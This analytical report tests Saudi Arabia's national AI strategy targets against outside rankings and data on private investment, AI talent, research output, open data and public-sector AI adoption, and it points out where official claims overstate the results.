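On 1 December 2025, Arab News' *Saudi Arabia ranks 3rd globally in leading AI models, job growth rate* reported that Stanford's AI Index had confirmed the kingdom's position "among the top 10 countries leading in AI". The article gives no overall rank but supports this claim with five rankings: third in AI models and in AI job growth, seventh in attracting talent, and eighth in public awareness and in scientific citations.

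The Vibrancy Tool combined 42 indicators in its previous edition, so a country could rank high on five of them and still miss the top ten overall. Stanford calculates overall ranks, and had released a new edition of the tool a week before the article appeared. An overall place in the top ten would have been the obvious figure to quote, so its absence is a reason to doubt the claim, though not proof that it is false. Al Majalla's *The global AI race heats up* names only the United States, China and India as the leaders of the 2025 edition.

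Even a published Stanford rank would be less fixed than the others. According to Stanford HAI's *Global AI Vibrancy Tool*, the default weights reflect the team's own view of what matters, and users can change them. A user who gave more weight to new models and job growth, where the kingdom does well, would rank it higher than one who stressed its weaker areas. The November 2025 edition also has fewer indicators and adds data for 2024 (Fattorini, Maslej and colleagues, 2025, *The Global AI Vibrancy Tool 2025*).

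The other claim, from the same month, is Al Amir's report that Saudi Arabia ranked fifth in the world and first among Arab countries in the growth of its AI sector. Al Amir attributed the result to a "Global AI Index". Tortoise's index has that name, but none of the seven categories in its 2024 edition measures growth. The figure could come from a later edition or from another index.

A rank for growth can't show that the kingdom has met its aim of ranking in the top 15, because growth rates favour countries that start from a low base. A country that goes from 10 AI companies to 30 grows faster than one that goes from 1,000 to 1,500, but it remains far smaller.

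### Whether the indices reward promises

Critics can say that these indices reward governments for publishing plans and pledging money, both of which are easier than building an AI industry. The 2024 Tortoise result strongly supports this view, since one of the index's authors attributed the kingdom's rise mainly to a promise. The Oxford Insights result supports it only partly. Without policy capacity, Saudi Arabia would rank three places lower and miss the target, but it would still be near the edge of the leading group.

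Arturo Bris directs the centre that compiles IMD's rankings. According to Chiraprapa, he said when the 2026 results came out that the countries most ready to benefit from AI are not necessarily those with the most impressive national AI rhetoric or the most separate projects.

Openness affects the scores too. Iida and colleagues think their index understates China's position because outsiders can see little of what its government does. They invite countries to send evidence of their work for the next edition. A government that publishes its achievements in English and answers such invitations will probably score higher than an equally capable one that does neither. SDAIA publishes a great deal, which is likely to help Saudi Arabia.

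The indices are still useful. The top-15 aim is about rank, so only a ranking can test it. The publishers are outside the Saudi government, and their detailed results include weaknesses that official announcements leave out, such as 60th place in talent and 47th in resilience. Plans and budgets also deserve some weight, because data centres and research groups take years to build and an index that counted only finished work would be slow to reflect serious new investment.

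Spending alone does not determine the rankings either. Singapore came third in the 2024 Tortoise index, although Middle East AI News puts its newly announced AI budget at $743m over five years, less than a fiftieth of the sum attributed to Saudi Arabia.

The low rank for talent is harder to interpret. Middle East AI News called it a clear sign of one of the kingdom's biggest challenges, but expected a dramatic improvement because of the scale of Saudi training programmes. That may be too hopeful, because most people in those programmes are taking a basic course, whereas Arab News describes the Tortoise category as covering the availability of skilled AI professionals. White thought the Emirates were more likely to attract such people from abroad, and warned that focusing too narrowly on state-led projects could limit innovation in the rest of the economy.

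The Boston Consulting Group's AI Maturity Matrix is the closest match to the Saudi strategy, because it scores countries under the same six headings. The firm found the Gulf states strong in ambition and weak in skills, investment and research. The skills and research results agree with Tortoise's low ranks for Saudi talent and research. Promised investment lifted the kingdom in the Tortoise index, but a country can lead the world in promised investment and still lag in what investors have actually spent, so the weak investment result does not necessarily contradict Tortoise's.

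## What outside data show on investment, talent, research and open data

Saudi Arabia ranked tenth in the world for private AI investment in 2025, but 20th of 21 countries for the number of leading AI researchers and inventors. Separate results like these are a more direct test of the strategy's individual targets than a composite index, which would merge them into one score.

### Private investment

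In August 2026, the Saudi communications ministry (MCIT) announced that a World Bank report had placed the kingdom among the top ten countries for private AI investment. The announcement, *World Bank 2026 Report Highlights Saudi Arabia's Progress in AI Investment* (2026), gives no sum, year or dataset for the ranking. It mentions that the Saudi communications minister sat on the report's advisory panel.

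The ranking probably comes from Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, which places Saudi Arabia tenth, with $2.03bn of investment in 2025. The World Bank's *World Development Report 2026* takes its AI talent figures from that report. If its investment figures also come from there, the two top-ten rankings count as one piece of evidence.

The underlying data come from Quid, a data company that counts venture capital, private equity and similar funding for AI companies that have raised more than $1.5m since 2013. The figure excludes acquisitions and share offerings, and Stanford HAI warns that it does not account for government-backed funding in countries like China. It is still closer to actual spending than the sums officials announce at technology fairs.

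Saudi Arabia ranked tenth, but companies in the United States raised $285.9bn, about 140 times as much as companies in Saudi Arabia. Singapore ($1.82bn) and South Korea ($1.78bn) were close behind Saudi Arabia, so one large deal could have changed the order.

The 2025 total equals about a tenth of the $20bn that the strategy promises by 2030. Earlier years add little. Saudi Arabia is not among the top 15 countries for the whole period from 2013 to 2025, in which the United Arab Emirates came 15th with $4.24bn. Saudi companies therefore raised less than that in thirteen years, and almost half or more of it in 2025 alone. If they raised as much every year until 2030 as they did in 2025, the total would be:

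less than $4.24bn + 5 × $2.03bn = less than $14.4bn

At that rate, at least $5.6bn of the $20bn would have to come from other sources. That is a modest amount, because the target also counts state money, and the state's Hexagon data centre alone should cost $2.7bn. The separate target of $8bn from abroad is harder to test because Stanford's chart does not distinguish foreign investors from local ones.

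The same report shows how far announcements and measured funding can differ. Its 2025 timeline includes a $5bn infrastructure deal between HUMAIN and Amazon Web Services, Amazon's cloud business. The deal is more than twice the kingdom's $2.03bn of private investment that year, so that figure cannot include all of it. Some of the deal may never appear in Quid's data, even after the partners have spent the money, because building a data centre is different from funding a company.

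Quid's data are also relevant to the target of 300 startups. Saudi Arabia was not on Quid's list of the countries with the most newly funded AI companies in 2025. Spain was 15th with 33, so Saudi Arabia had at most 33. South Korea had 59 but raised less money than Saudi Arabia, which suggests that a few large deals made up most of the Saudi total. The kingdom could still have 300 startups, since some can operate without outside funding and many may have raised money in earlier years. But at 33 a year, investors would need about nine years to fund 300.

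### AI talent

Stanford gets its talent data from LinkedIn and from Zeki, a data company. LinkedIn covers the broad AI workforce, while Zeki covers a much smaller group of people outside China who have contributed to AI research, datasets or new models.

The share of LinkedIn members in Saudi Arabia who count as AI talent grew by 113% between 2019 and 2025, the third-fastest growth, behind the United Arab Emirates (121%) and India (120%). Arab News' *Saudi Arabia leads in AI security, privacy, cryptography and women's empowerment* wrongly reported it as the fastest in the world.

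The level is much lower. Israel leads with 2.10%, Cyprus comes 15th with 0.95%, and Saudi Arabia is below both. Stanford HAI gives the Saudi share separately for women (0.76%) and men (0.48%), and reports that women make up 33.2% of the kingdom's AI talent on LinkedIn. Together these figures imply that about 24% of Saudi members are women, which gives an overall share of:

24% × 0.76% + 76% × 0.48% = about 0.55%

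Saudi Arabia's share must therefore have been about 0.26% in 2019. It more than doubled but rose by only 0.29 percentage points. If Israel's share had grown by 20% to reach 2.10%, it would have gained 0.35 points, and the gap between the two countries would have widened even though the Saudi share grew more than five times as fast.

In 2025 Saudi Arabia gained a net 1.77 AI workers per 10,000 LinkedIn members through migration, the fourth-highest rate, behind Luxembourg, the United Arab Emirates and Australia. The Saudi Ministry of Communications and Information Technology named Luxembourg, Australia and Switzerland as the other leaders and left out the Emirates, whose rate of 4.40 was more than twice Saudi Arabia's.

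A share of 0.55% is 55 people per 10,000 LinkedIn members, so the net inflow added about 3% to the kingdom's AI workforce in 2025. The share grew an average of about 13% a year from 2019. If 2025 was a typical year for migration, most of that growth came from people already in the country who graduated, retrained or added AI skills to their profiles. This fits the government's emphasis on training, although LinkedIn's data cannot show how many of them took a state course.

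Zeki's data give a similar picture for researchers and inventors. The table sets the two sources side by side.

| Measure | Source | Saudi figure | Saudi rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth in AI share of members, 2019–2025 | LinkedIn | 113% | 3rd |
| AI share of members, 2025 | LinkedIn | About 0.55% | Below 15th |
| Net migration per 10,000 members, 2025 | LinkedIn | 1.77 | 4th |
| Leading AI authors and inventors, 2025 | Zeki | 3,430 | 20th of 21 |
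| Net migration of authors and inventors, 2025 | Zeki | About 3 a month | 3rd of 21 |
| Women among authors and inventors, 2025 | Zeki | 32.3% | 1st of 21 |

Saudi Arabia ranks high for talent growth and migration but low for the amount of talent it has. Tortoise also ranked it low for talent in 2024, in 60th place.

Zeki's count of 3,430 is the closest outside measure of progress towards the target of 5,000 experts committed to innovation, and equals 69% of it. The two figures are only loosely comparable, because Zeki looks for published or otherwise visible work, while SDAIA has set no such requirement. Many capable engineers in companies would not appear in Zeki's data.

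In 2025, Saudi Arabia gained more leading authors and inventors than it lost, reversing the earlier trend, but the gain was small. According to the World Bank, the kingdom lost an average of one a month between 2011 and 2024. MCIT reports "a net inflow of 3.08" for 2025 without giving a unit. The figure is a monthly average, so the net gain over the year was about 37 people, or 1% of the total.

Women's share in Saudi Arabia, 32.3%, is the highest among Zeki's 21 countries, ahead of Australia, Italy and Canada. LinkedIn's data cover more countries and more kinds of worker. The Saudi share there is almost the same, but it is lower than in the United States (34.3%), Singapore (38.0%) and Romania (42.0%). Saudi women on LinkedIn are more likely than Saudi men to work in AI, which is true of only one other country, India, among the 41 for which Stanford gives figures by sex. The strategy's nine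 published goals do not include a target for women.

### Research

The strategy aims to place Saudi Arabia among the top 20 countries for peer-reviewed data and AI publications. Stanford HAI counts about 258,000 AI publications in computer science for 2024 but gives national shares for only a few countries, including China (17.8%), India (7.6%) and the United States (7.3%). The Middle East and North Africa produced 4.3%, or about 11,000 publications, which Stanford does not break down by country. Stanford planned to release complete national results by the end of 2026.

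A rank based on those results would not match the target exactly. Stanford's total includes about 62,500 papers from repositories, where researchers can post work that has not been peer reviewed. It covers only publications in English, and 39% of them have no identified country. Stanford also gives each country full credit for a joint paper, which favours countries whose researchers often work with foreign partners. A paper by one author in Riyadh and nine in California adds as much to the Saudi count as a paper written entirely in Riyadh.

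Saudi Arabia's share of the world's AI papers is probably rising. SDAIA reports that the number of Saudi AI papers grew by an average of 37.4% a year from 2021 to 2025, while Stanford's worldwide count grew by 6.3% in 2024. The two sources may define an AI paper differently, but that is unlikely to account for the whole gap.

Citations are a better guide to influence than the number of papers. Arab News reported in December 2025 that Saudi Arabia ranked eighth in scientific citations. SDAIA never said how it would count publications, so it could argue that a citation rank qualifies, though the number of papers is the more natural reading of the target. Saudi Arabia is not among the ten places in Stanford's chart of the 100 most-cited AI papers of each year. This is only weak evidence that the kingdom is less prominent at the very top of the field, since Stanford selected the places to show.

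The best-known research claim from the 2026 report is that Saudi Arabia "ranked first globally" in AI security, privacy and cryptography, as Arab News put it. The claim comes from a chart based on Zeki's data that shows what each country's AI authors and inventors specialise in. In Saudi Arabia, 15% of them work on security, privacy and cryptography, compared with 13% in India and 12% in the Emirates. Multiplying these shares by the size of each group gives the number of people:

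- Saudi Arabia: 15% of 3,430 = about 510
- India: 13% of 50,460 = about 6,560
- United Arab Emirates: 12% of 3,090 = about 370

India has almost 13 times as many AI security specialists as Saudi Arabia. The United States has 220,520 authors and inventors, and even if only 1% of them worked on security, it would have more than four times as many specialists as Saudi Arabia. The chart shows that Saudi researchers concentrate on security more than researchers elsewhere, which may be a sensible choice for a small research community. It does not measure the quality of their work or the security of the kingdom's AI systems.

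### Open data

SDAIA promised a top-ten place in an open data index without naming one. The main candidates measure different things.

| Index | Publisher | What it assesses |
|---|---|---|
| Open Data Inventory | Open Data Watch, a non-profit organisation | How complete official statistics are, and how easily people can download and reuse them |
| Open Government Data Index | United Nations | Government policies and portals for open data, as part of a survey of online government |
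| Global Data Barometer | An international research network | Rules, skills, availability and use of data for the public good, as judged largely by country researchers |

A country with an excellent statistics office could do well in the Open Data Inventory even if its ministries published almost none of their own records. A new national portal and a clear policy would help more in the UN index. A top-ten place in one of these indices would therefore meet the target only by that index's definition.

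The promise to make government data open by default, which is due to extend to the whole government after 2025, is stricter than the ranking target. To test it, an auditor would have to list the data each public body holds, remove whatever the body has good reason to keep private, and check how much of the rest is online. SDAIA's count of 21,800 open datasets is a poor substitute for this check, because an agency can raise the count by splitting one annual file into twelve monthly ones without releasing anything new.

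Sharing data within government is also different from opening it to the public. According to MCIT, the World Bank's report describes an SDAIA platform that connects data from more than 60 public bodies and presents it as a model for other countries. Such a platform can improve public services and help officials build AI systems by letting ministries use one another's records, but it does not make those records available to researchers, companies or citizens.

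### What public servants say about their use of AI

Saudi Arabia came first in the *Public Sector AI Adoption Index 2026*. Public First, a British research consultancy, produced the index for the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank in Washington, with sponsorship from Google. It surveyed 3,335 public servants online in ten countries, about 300 in each. Public First reports that 54% of respondents worked in local or regional government and 36% in national government, and that 42% were office or operational staff without managerial roles.

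The index turns their answers into scores from 0 to 100 on five subjects, which the Center for Data Innovation lists as enthusiasm for AI, confidence and support in using it, approved tools and clear guidance, use in everyday work, and access to training. Only one of the five measures use, so a country whose public servants like AI and feel well supported will score higher than one where they use it just as much but are more sceptical.

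Middle East AI News' *Saudi Arabia leads world in public sector AI adoption* (2026) reports that the kingdom ranked first on all five measures in an index of public sector AI adoption. About two-thirds of Saudi respondents used AI every day, and 77% said their organisation had invested in it. The index covers only ten countries and excludes the United Arab Emirates, so the result is weaker than the headline suggests.

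The sample is also small. Even if Public First had chosen its 300 Saudi respondents at random, the two-thirds figure would have a margin of error of about five percentage points. People who answer online surveys may use digital tools more than their colleagues do, in which case the true figure would be lower.

The answers are good evidence that many Saudi public servants have access to AI tools and consider using them normal, but weaker evidence of how much of their work they do with them. A person who asks a chatbot to correct one email a day and a person who processes every case with AI can both report daily use. Some respondents may also overstate their use because AI is a national priority and their employer promotes it. Software records would show how often people use the tools, and comparing waiting times or error rates would show whether services had improved. Across all ten countries,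 only 18% of respondents thought their government used AI effectively, according to ITIF's *Over 70% of Public Servants Worldwide Use AI* (2026).

Google sells AI tools to governments. This may have influenced the choice of questions, in which enthusiasm and adoption count as successes in themselves, but it does not make the Saudi answers false.

The most useful result for the strategy, reported by Middle East AI News, is that 84% of Saudi respondents had received training on AI tools. If that held for all of the kingdom's roughly 1.2 million public employees, about a million of them, equal to a quarter of the citizen workforce, would have had some training. That would be substantial progress toward the 40% literacy target from the public sector alone. But half of respondents said the training focused more on complying with rules than on practical skills, and SDAIA has not said whether such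 training counts as basic AI literacy.
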